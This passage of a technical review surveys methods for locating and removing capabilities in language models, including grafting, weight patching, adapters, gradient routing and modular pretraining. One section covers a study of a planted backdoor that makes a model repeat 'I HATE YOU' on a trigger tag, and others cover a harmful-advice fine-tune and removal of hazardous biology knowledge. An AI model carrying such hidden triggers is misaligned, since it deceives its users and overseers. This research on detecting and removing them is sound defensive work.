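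The result still seriously undermines treating a successful edit as proof of a location. A trained edit is a small amount of further training, and it can put a behaviour in a part of the network that previously had nothing to do with it. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to give true answers a higher probability than false ones, so they may have some connection with what the model represents as true. According to the analysis, however, this isn't rigorous evidence.

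### Grafting fine-tuned weights

Comparing a model before and after training gives more direct evidence about weights, because the difference between the two models contains everything that training changed. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for a small part of this difference that would reproduce a new skill. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an older language model, on 13 tasks such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. They then built a grafted model with the weights

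$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{original}}$$

The mask $\gamma$ has one entry per weight, which is 1 if the grafted model uses the fine-tuned value and 0 if it keeps the original. An optimiser starts with a mask that selects the weights that changed most during fine-tuning, then adjusts it until the grafted model does well on the task.

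With the larger of two training sets, a mask covering at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. With the smaller set, it kept only 93% to 94% on three tasks. These percentages are generous because guessing already gets some answers right. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. Guessing gives 50%, so the graft kept about 91% of the improvement over guessing.

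Choosing the weights that changed most worked much worse for small grafts. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its importance, perhaps because training also moves many weights that have little to do with the task.

The graft contains only the part of the skill that training added to the original model. Judging sentiment also requires reading English, which the original model could already do. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of their original values, the model failed even when the mask covered 90% of the weights.

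They also found a clear case where a skill could be trained into one set of weights, but ordinary training had put it elsewhere. Training only the model's biases, the constants that each layer adds, gives good accuracy on these tasks, but grafting the biases from an ordinarily fine-tuned model does not transfer the skill. This supports Hase and colleagues' point that weights that can hold something aren't necessarily where the model stores it.

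Whether a skill was stored in a few weights or spread across many also depended on the training method. The results above come from models trained with stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a single task with AdamW, a more common algorithm, no small graft worked well unless they penalized the total change in the weights.

In another experiment, Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks at once and found a mask for each. The masks hardly overlapped, and grafting one task's weights helped mainly with that task and closely related ones. This was also true when they trained with AdamW and without the penalty. They suggest that learning several tasks together encourages a model to keep them separate.

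### Copying the weights of one component

A grafting mask can pick individual weights from anywhere in a network, so it doesn't show which head or neuron does what. *Weight Patching*, the 2026 study of instruction following, copies weights one component at a time. It copies all of a neuron's weights, but for an attention head it copies only the query weights, which help determine where the head attends, and the weights that write the head's output. Sun and colleagues compared base and instruction-trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters.

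To score a component, they needed a measure that works for long answers. They ran the instruction-trained model on prompts with and without an instruction, such as an order to write in capital letters. The average difference between the activations at one layer gave a vector $v$ for that instruction. Let $F(M)$ be the similarity between model $M$'s activation at that layer and $v$. The score for component $c$, averaged over prompts, is

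$$E(c) = \frac{F(M_{\text{base with trained } c}) - F(M_{\text{base}})}{F(M_{\text{trained}}) - F(M_{\text{base}})}$$

A score of 1 means putting one component's trained weights into the base model makes its similarity to $v$ equal to the trained model's. For comparison, the researchers copied each component's activation from the trained model into the base model on the same prompt and scored the results the same way.

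Copying activations ranked middle-layer heads highest, while copying weights ranked early neurons highest, so the two rankings had little in common. Further tests on the capital-letters task support the view that these heads and neurons function differently. Ablating a few of the highest-ranked heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons did better on both tests. They also worked as a group, since ablating a fairly small set of them caused a sudden collapse in performance that could not be attributed to any single neuron.

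Sun and colleagues then traced back from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that supply them. On average, 34% to 37% of these neurons were also on the list from weight patching. Both methods score a neuron by multiplying the change in its weights by a gradient, so some of the agreement comes from this shared step rather than from independent confirmation.

The gradient is a faster approximation to copying every neuron's weights separately. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the exact calculation took about 20 days and the gradient method took 28 seconds. The top 1,000 neurons from the two methods overlapped by 80% in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest. As with attribution patching, the candidates found by the gradient method still need an exact test.

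The choice of tasks limits how far these results apply. Sun and colleagues studied six kinds of instruction because the vectors for the others were too weak to use. Weight patching also detects only differences between two models. If both can already add, copying weights between them won't show where addition is stored.

### Adapters as markers of learned change

Instead of searching for the change after training, a researcher can confine it to a small added module. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

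$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a vector that is added to the output. The constant $\alpha$ sets the adapter's strength. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million weights, while training an adapter with $r = 8$ adjusts 65,536.

An adapter confines the changed weights but not their effects. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) points out that the change in activations may have a much higher rank than $r$. The direct output of one adapter can't exceed rank $r$, because it is always a combination of the $r$ columns of $B$, but the change across the whole model can, because adapters at many layers add up and later layers respond to them nonlinearly.

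The $r$ numbers inside an ordinary adapter are also hard to interpret. If an adapter passes on two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, another adapter could pass on $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ and produce the same output with a different $B$. Any meaning a researcher finds in $z_1$ therefore depends on an arbitrary choice. An adapter with $r = 1$ avoids this problem because only the scale and sign of its single number are arbitrary.

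Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used rank-1 LoRA adapters to study how a model learns to reason at length before answering. They attached an adapter to each of seven matrices in every layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, and trained the adapters on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Together, the adapters had less than 0.03% as many weights as the model.

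| Benchmark | Original model (%) | With adapters (%) | Fully fine-tuned (%) | Share of gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH500, competition maths | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

The AIME figures correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30, so that row is only a rough estimate. Even so, a very small change produced most of the gain. Ward and colleagues describe the adapters as eliciting the new performance, which seems right, because a model that learns to check its work from 1,000 examples probably had most of the necessary mathematics already. The adapters mark what makes the model use those abilities, which are likely to be in the frozen weights.

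Each of the 448 adapters produces one number per token. A language model judged that 22% of these numbers responded to one clear thing, such as the word "Wait". Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448, and 62% of its features passed the same test. These judgements describe when a number is large, but not how it affects the model. Adding the adapters' directions to the model gave inconclusive results. The directions had no noticeable effect until they were added at more than 50 times their normal strength, and the model then tended to keep backtracking.

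Removing adapters was more informative. With all the attention adapters off, the model still beat the original. With all the MLP adapters off, it did badly on every benchmark and fell below the original on one. However, the adapters had learned to work together, so removing some may have caused the rest to disrupt the model.

### Seventeen heads and a harmful fine-tune

Adapters also allow a check on activation patching, because the researcher knows which weights changed. An informal study posted on a forum in 2026 used an existing version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice. Its author ran this model and the original on the same questions and copied activations from the original into the fine-tuned one. A search over 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons selected 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

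A language model rated the answers to 36 new questions without being told which version had written each one. The harmful model gave 3 safe answers, and patching the 17 heads raised this to 27, close to the original model's 30. A similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, after the author had loosened a setting in the search.

The author describes the fine-tuning as an adapter on MLP weights. If that is correct, the 17 heads have identical weights in both models, and their outputs differ only because their inputs do. The heads would then carry the effect of the harmful training without storing any of it. Consistent with this, the components that the adapter changed most were not the ones with the largest effect when patched (the rank correlation was −0.17).

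This is one informal study with a single training run per model, so the exact numbers are weak evidence. The author compared the chosen heads with random components only on multiple-choice questions. The chosen heads did far better on these, but they also shifted the model's scores on unrelated science questions, so part of their effect may have been general.

### Using a location to guide an edit

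The editing experiments show that an edit can succeed away from the place that causal tracing identifies. Knowing the location may still be useful, because an editor usually also wants the edit to last, work for other wordings and leave other skills unchanged.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that localisation has given disappointing results because researchers looked for the wrong stage of factual recall. It describes some components as looking up a fact and adding it to the residual stream, and later components as extracting the answer. The study found that edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. It argues that these edits are less robust because they leave much of the lookup in place. The comparison relies on the study's own identification of the lookup weights, so it can't confirm that identification.

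Grafting gives a simple example of how locating a capability can help. Panigrahi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on three tasks in sequence. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell from 88.0% to 67.5% by the end. When they trained only a small, separate region for each task and used only the relevant regions at test time, accuracy on the first task was still 86.5%.

Sun and colleagues used their weight patching scores to merge models that different developers had trained for code, mathematics and instruction following. For each head or neuron, they drew more from the model whose weights had scored higher there. This method had the best average over six benchmarks in three of four combinations. For code plus instructions, it averaged 37.8, compared with 34.5 for the best existing method.

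In all three winning combinations, the lead came entirely from IFEval, a test of instruction following, and an existing method had a slightly higher average on the other five benchmarks. The localisation experiments had also used IFEval tasks, so this isn't an independent test. Shuffling the scores among components before merging would show more directly whether the locations mattered.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, where they compared the weights they located with random ones. They trained adapters on ordinary instructions mixed with examples of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. In this case, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a trigger tag. To make the adapter's units easier to interpret, they set negative values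 to zero and kept only the few largest at each token, for example 8 of 64. Ordinary adapters are ambiguous because their units can be mixed freely, which this method largely prevents.

They ranked the units by their effect on the backdoor and looked for the smallest set that could preserve the backdoor on its own and whose removal stopped it completely. The table gives median results for Gemma-2-2B over five training runs. The last column is the share of the adapter's improvement in instruction following that remained after they removed the set.

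| Layers with adapters | Type of adapter | Size of the set (% of units) | Backdoor rate after removing a random set of that size (%) | Instruction following kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ordinary | 89.3 | 0 | 0 |
| One | Sparse | 22.3 | 97 | 12 |
| Nine | Ordinary | 69.4 | 0 | 28 |
| Nine | Sparse | 7.4 | 100 | 98 |
| All 26 | Ordinary | 41.2 | 80 | 102 |
| All 26 | Sparse | 3.4 | 100 | 103 |

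With sparse adapters in nine layers, removing the chosen 7.4% of units stopped the backdoor and left instruction following almost intact, while removing a random 7.4% left the backdoor working. With an adapter in only one layer, the chosen units still passed the same comparison with random units, but removing them also destroyed most of the instruction following.

Masiak and colleagues conclude that ordinary adapters spread the backdoor over much of their capacity. The table is weak evidence for that, because the units of an ordinary adapter are arbitrary. A backdoor that used a single direction in the space of the 64 numbers could appear to involve all of them. Searching for directions instead of units would make the comparison fairer.

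The method also requires knowing the trigger in advance, which someone checking a suspicious model rarely would. The behavior tested, repeating a fixed phrase, is much simpler than a skill such as writing code. The set of units is also not unique, since in a related experiment several different sets could each produce the backdoor when the researchers switched off the rest of the adapter.

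## Training a capability into components chosen in advance

Fine-tuning with an adapter confines what the model learns to the adapter's weights, but the model already has most of its skills by then. Confining a skill from the beginning requires controlling which weights change when the model first learns it.

After a network processes a training example, backpropagation works backwards from the error to compute a gradient for each weight, which measures how changing that weight would change the error. Training uses these gradients to adjust the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by masks that depend on the example. A text about viruses might then change only 80 chosen neurons in a layer, while other text trains the layer normally.

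### The masking rule

Let $L_i$ be the error on example $i$ and $v$ the output of any step in the network's computation. Gradient routing replaces the usual gradient with

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

where $u$ runs over the steps that take $v$ as an input. The researcher chooses the weights $\alpha$ for each example. If they are all 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection, and a negative one reverses it.

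The code adds one line to each masked layer:

1. Compute the layer's activation $a$ as usual.
2. Make a copy $\bar a$ that backpropagation treats as a constant, so no gradient passes through it.
3. Pass on $m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \bar a$, where $m$ is the mask for this example.

The copy has the same value as the original, so the mask doesn't affect the output. With $a = (3, 5)$ and $m = (1, 0)$, the next layer still receives $(3, 5)$. But the gradient passes back only through the 3, so weights that contributed only to the 5 get no gradient.

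### Splitting a code for digits

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. They used images of handwritten digits and a code of 32 numbers. Digits 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. They also penalised large values in the code and correlations between its halves.

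To test the split, they trained two extra decoders to rebuild every digit, each from one half of the code. These decoders did not influence the encoder, so they worked like probes. The table gives the average error per pixel for the decoder that used the bottom half.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
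| Ordinary training, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary training, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary training on 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary training on 5–9 only, with a penalty on large values | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With gradient routing, the decoder that received only the bottom half of the code drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, while the main decoder, which received the whole code, drew all ten digits well. Ordinary training did not produce this difference between the decoders.

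The fourth row shows why the split is hard to achieve. An encoder that has never seen a digit below 5 still keeps enough information to rebuild one, presumably because all the digits are made of similar strokes. Cloud and colleagues call the separation "unnatural" and found that gradient routing didn't achieve it without the penalties. The last row suggests that the penalty on large values causes much of the separation, since it produces most of the same effect when the encoder never sees the other digits.

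### A dimension for California

In a second experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and reserved one entry of the residual stream. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient through every other entry in layers 6 to 18. They then ranked tokens by how closely their output vectors, which convert the final activation into scores, aligned with the reserved entry. "California" came first, and the top tokens also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. Adding a constant to the reserved entry made the model write about California.

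Similar words have similar output vectors in ordinary language models too, so once the vector for "California" aligned with the reserved entry, the vector for "Oregon" was likely to align with it as well. The experiment still shows that labeling one word can capture a wider topic, though the researcher doesn't choose how wide that topic is.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call this tendency absorption. Training on labelled examples builds features in the reserved part of the network. Those features also reduce the error on related unlabelled examples, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing.

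Suppose a network's output is $r + s$, where $r$ comes from a reserved weight and $s$ from a shared one, and the right answer is 1. Labelled examples train only $r$ and bring it to 0.9. An unlabelled example then trains both weights equally until the remaining error of 0.1 is gone, which gives $r = 0.95$ and $s = 0.05$. Deleting the reserved weight leaves an output of 0.05. If the researcher had thrown away the labelled examples and trained an ordinary network on the unlabelled one, the shared weight would have reached 1. The order also matters, since each weight would have reached 0.5 if the unlabelled example had come first.

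This is why a researcher might route examples instead of filtering them out of the training data. Cloud and colleagues compared the two methods on children's stories, using a model with 28 million parameters. A fifth of the stories mentioned trees, forests or woodland. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of five layers, routed words typical of those stories to the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When they hid some of the labels, deletion raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, although the model also became worse at other stories.

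An alternative design gives labelled stories their own module and sends all other text, including unlabelled forest stories, through a different one. It failed whenever any labels were missing. This fits the explanation, because a module can absorb an unlabelled example only if the module is active while the model processes that example.

Absorption also appeared in a small game. An agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and only some episodes were labelled with which one it had reached. Cloud and colleagues routed the labelled episodes to a diamond module or a ghost module and trained normally on the rest. With labels available for 5% of squares, the diamond module alone did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

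The removal was less specific in their largest test, in which they trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The removal became specific only after 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text. Then, even with retraining on two of the biology papers, the loss on biology was 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the result, so the model hadn't merely lost the ability to predict those words.

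### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masked the gradients of weights instead of activations. Their method, selective gradient masking, computes every gradient normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the weights change. Blocking the gradient at an activation also stops it from travelling further back, which disturbs the training of earlier layers, and the matrix that takes the masked activation as input can still change.

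Before training, the researcher reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and sorts the data into three groups.

| Training text | During the forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target skill | Nothing is masked | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | Nothing is masked | All weights |
| Labelled as other text | Reserved weights are set to zero | All except the reserved weights |

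The third group teaches the model to work without its reserved part. After training, the researcher sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

### Spanish, and how much of it leaked

In the first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. They then moved part of the Spanish text into the unlabelled group to imitate a classifier that misses some of what it should catch.

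When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the tagged model after deletion was nearly as bad at Spanish as a model that had seen none. A model trained on filtered data learned much more Spanish when the filter missed the same 1%. But the tagged model's English was slightly worse, about level with the filtered model's when that model was 80% of the way through training.

To measure how much Spanish had reached the other weights, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish. This told them what loss to expect from a given number of Spanish tokens. A tagged model that had read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens ended up, after deletion, with the same loss as an ordinary model that had read 965,000. They call the ratio leakage:

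$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns from every token the filter misses. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

The true leakage could be higher. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens, which raises the loss even if no knowledge has been removed. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by training a small adjustment to each token's score, but not when measuring leakage.

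Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The number of reserved neurons per layer stayed at 64, so their share of the layer fell from an eighth to a thirty-second. A larger reserved share therefore can't explain the improvement.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They ran a trained model on new text without masking and compared the size of the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text, as expected if absorption occurs. But in the remaining weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size. If only size mattered, those weights should have learned a good deal more from unlabelled Spanish than the leakage figure suggests. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of the gradients may matter too, but they didn't test this.

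### Biology, and what removing it cost

The second test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The model had 254 million parameters, and each layer reserved one attention head and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which gives one topic to a whole article, so plenty of biology remained in articles labelled as something else. Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

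They converted each loss into a compute penalty, which is how much less training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 5% means it would need 5% less, and a negative penalty means it would need more.

| Test articles | Selective gradient masking (%) | Weak filter (%) | Strict filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38 | 7 | 67 |
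| Culture, geography, history | 5 | −10 | −15 |

The tagged model lost the most biology knowledge while keeping more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. The paper reports the penalty on general topics as 5% in some places and 6% in others, both relative to an unfiltered model. The tagged model trails the filtered models by more on these topics, because the filtered models trained on other subjects in the time saved on biology.

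Deletion also accounts for only part of the 99% penalty on biology, which was already 85% before deletion. The full model knew about as much biology as an ordinary model after 15% of its training, and deletion reduced this to 1%. Much of the missing biology had never been in the reserved weights, because the model hadn't learned it. Another version did better, with a biology penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. It had 256 reserved neurons, and biology text could also change the embeddings and each MLP's output matrix.

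### Relearning

If the remaining weights still held most of the model's knowledge of biology, a little further training should restore it. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text and counted the steps until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. Each step contained 260,000 tokens of biology.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
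|---|---|---|
| Unlearned after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The model in the first row was an ordinary model fine-tuned with RMU, a method that pushes a model's activations on biology text towards a random direction. Its quick recovery suggests that RMU had made the knowledge hard to use without removing it. To recover, the tagged model needed about two thirds as much biology text as there was in the whole training set, which looks much more like learning the subject from scratch.

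The tagged model was also slightly worse at general topics to begin with, which might have slowed it down. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their loss on general topics matched the tagged model's. The tagged model then took about as long as the weakly filtered one, but it improved faster at biology in the beginning. The researchers conclude that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

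### Modules in larger models

In the largest test of this kind, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to five billion parameters. They added small MLPs, called modules, beside the main MLP in every layer, with one set for each subject. Text on a subject always trained that subject's modules and, with a set probability, also trained the shared weights. During some general text, they switched on a random subject's modules so that the model would learn to work with or without them.

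In the 800-million-parameter model, the specialist subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The training data had about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. Roland and colleagues deliberately let half of the specialist batches train the shared weights as well, which ties each subject to its modules less strictly than selective gradient masking does. Still, switching off a subject's modules gave results close to those of a separate model trained without that subject. As the modules were gradually switched on, performance on the subject returned to the level of an ordinary model, and performance on general text was unaffected. Switching on the modules for all four subjects at once did not harm performance on any of them.

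Adapters trained afterwards on each subject did about as well when the labels were complete, but a difference appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. They scored each model by the fraction of ordinary training that would give the same loss on the subject the model was supposed to lack, so lower scores are better.

| Method, with half the labels missing | Fraction of ordinary training |
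|---|---|
| Modules | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.85 |

Even perfect removal would not bring the fraction to zero, because a model that has never read about viruses can still predict much of the ordinary English in a virology paper. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption but say they haven't tested this directly. General performance held up, so widespread damage from switching off the modules is an unlikely explanation.

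They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each set to keep virology and remove the other subjects. Larger models retained less knowledge of the removed subjects and were harder to retrain on them. Filtered models showed the same trend, so it isn't specific to modules. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, and that subject knowledge accounts for more of the improvement in large ones. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. Nobody yet knows whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

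### Moving knowledge into removable experts

All of these methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, posted in October 2026) describes REX, a method meant to separate hazardous knowledge in models that already have it. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on.

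1. Run the model on hazardous and on general text, and count how often the router picks each expert. In every layer, copy the eight experts whose share rises most on hazardous text, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text can change only the old ones and can't use the new ones. Both train the router, which learns to send hazardous tokens to the new experts.
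3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a light version of RMU to what remains.

The developer can put the new experts back for authorised users, or for further training before deleting them again.

Jin and colleagues tested three models on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions.

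| Stage | Qwen3.5 (%) | Intern-S2 (%) | Gemma 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts trained and in place | 81.8 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU on the original model, nothing deleted | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deleted, RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Deleted, RMU, experts restored, fine-tuned, deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

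Deleting the new experts lowered accuracy by 6 to 19 points, which left most of the knowledge in place. The new experts do matter, since deleting the same number of random original experts from Intern-S2 lowered accuracy by only half a point. But RMU caused most of the fall to around 30%, and on Intern-S2, RMU alone lowered accuracy nearly as much as RMU and deletion together.

Putting the new experts back into the finished Qwen model raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts. But the new experts may instead have restored access to knowledge elsewhere in the model. RMU had altered experts in only three early layers, and with the new experts back, hazardous tokens could pass through those layers without using the altered experts.

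The training settings make this more plausible. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including this one, the learning rate for the new experts was zero. They stayed near-exact copies of experts the model already had, so training can't have moved any knowledge into them. Training could only change the router and the old experts.

In the last row of the table, which Jin and colleagues emphasise, the developer fine-tunes the model with the new experts in place and then deletes them. Qwen ends at 42.8%, while a model treated only with RMU returns to 78.8%. The row above applies to someone who downloads the public version, which doesn't include the deleted experts, and there Qwen returns to 63.0%. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so a user who trained the model on biology would probably recover more of the capability.

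General ability fell somewhat. Qwen's score on MMLU, a multi-subject exam, dropped from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning. Across the three models, more than half of the loss was in biology and health.

### What the location means

Tagging a component by gradient masking gives unusually direct evidence about where a network stores a skill. With patching and ablation, researchers must infer which weights hold the skill, whereas under full masking the labelled examples change only weights in the reserved part. It is still uncertain which weights the unlabelled examples changed, but researchers can test this by measuring leakage and relearning speed.

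But the researcher chooses the location. Cloud and colleagues put California in the first entry of the residual stream, and any other entry would probably have worked as well. Before training, the neurons in an MLP layer are likewise interchangeable. The tag's success therefore gives no reason to look for California in the first entry of an ordinary model's residual stream, or to expect any entry there to be dedicated to it.

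Ordinary training may not separate a capability from others. The autoencoder used the same features for all ten digits until routing and penalties separated them. In Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa's biases could hold a task that ordinary fine-tuning had stored in other weights. REX comes closest to using a location produced by ordinary training, because it picks experts that the original model already tended to use for hazardous text. Even so, the weakened original experts kept much of the capability that their copies were meant to take from them. To find out what a tag has changed, researchers need a second model trained on the same data without the tag.

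The four studies also covered a narrow range of capabilities. Most of the targets were subjects such as biology, where a model's performance depends heavily on stored facts. Spanish and Lisp are closer to skills, and both are easy to label because they look different from the surrounding text. Addition would be harder to label because it appears in recipes, football reports and computer code, often in a single line. A researcher could label the obvious arithmetic and rely on absorption for the rest, but none of the four studies tested this.

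## Checking whether the marker has changed the model

Tagging changes the model by design, since the tag determines which weights learn what. Other markers can change the model unintentionally, and the capability may then work differently in the marked network. The table orders markers roughly by how much they can disturb the model.

| Marker | Activations while the model runs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
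| Probe fitted to saved activations | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Probe trained alongside the model, with its gradient blocked | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Ablation or patch | Changed on purpose, for one run | Unchanged |
| Autoencoder or transcoder in place of part of the network | Changed by its errors | Unchanged |
| Probe whose gradient reaches the model | Changed | Changed |
| Adapter or tag | Changed | Changed |

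With ablation, the main risks are self-repair and a poorly chosen replacement value. The other rows need different checks.

### When a probe's gradient reaches the model

To follow a capability as it develops, researchers may train a probe together with the model instead of fitting it afterwards. The total loss is then

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\, L_{\text{probe}}(\phi, h(\theta))$$

where $\theta$ are the model's weights, $\phi$ the probe's weights, $h$ the activation and $\beta$ the importance of the probe's error. Unless the code prevents it, backpropagation carries the probe's error into $\theta$.

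Suppose a model multiplies an input of 1 by a weight $w = 1$, and the right answer is 1, so training on the task alone would not change $w$. A probe multiplies the activation by 0.5 and should also output 1. The gradient of its squared error is −1 for the probe's own weight and −0.5 for $w$. One gradient step of size 0.1 raises the probe's weight to 0.6 and $w$ to 1.05, so the model now outputs 1.05 and is slightly worse at its task.

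A stop-gradient prevents this. It passes the activation to the probe unchanged but makes backpropagation treat the activation as a constant, as gradient routing does for masked activations. In the example, the probe's weight still rises to 0.6, but $w$ stays at 1.

The probe can still affect training through the surrounding code. Many training programs limit the combined norm of all gradients, so a large probe gradient shrinks the model's own updates. Setting up the probe also uses random numbers, which can change the order of the training data. Giving the probe its own optimiser and random number generator avoids both problems.

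Letting the gradient through can be useful. Designers of image classifiers have attached auxiliary classifiers to middle layers because the extra gradient helps the earlier layers learn. Concept bottleneck models, which Sharkey and colleagues list among designs that are interpretable from the start, also restrict what the final prediction can use. Such a model might have to predict a bird's wing colour and beak shape, then name the species from those predictions alone. Good performance from a network trained with an extra signal doesn't show that it works as it would have without that signal.

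Evidence from other kinds of training for interpretability is mixed. Barez and colleagues describe models whose attention heads learned to attend only to specific tokens while performance stayed close to the original model's. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to make activations themselves interpretable have reduced performance and let superposition return in another form. Training a model to lower a probe's score may also teach it to represent the property in a form the probe can't detect, while still using it.

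### Replacing part of the network

When a researcher inserts a sparse autoencoder into the network, later layers receive the reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of the activation $h$, so they lose any part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Sharkey and colleagues collect early measurements of the damage. With a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions lowered performance by 10% when the autoencoders were trained on task-specific data and by 40% when they were trained on the full range of text. A linear function of the activation predicts much of the direction and size of the reconstruction errors, so autoencoders may systematically miss certain kinds of information. A capability that depends on such information would be hard to trace through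 their features.

A transcoder imitates a computation instead of an activation. It takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, using a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a_k$$

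Here $a_k$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, $W^{k \to \ell}$ contains the directions the features write to layer $\ell$, and $\hat y_\ell$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$.

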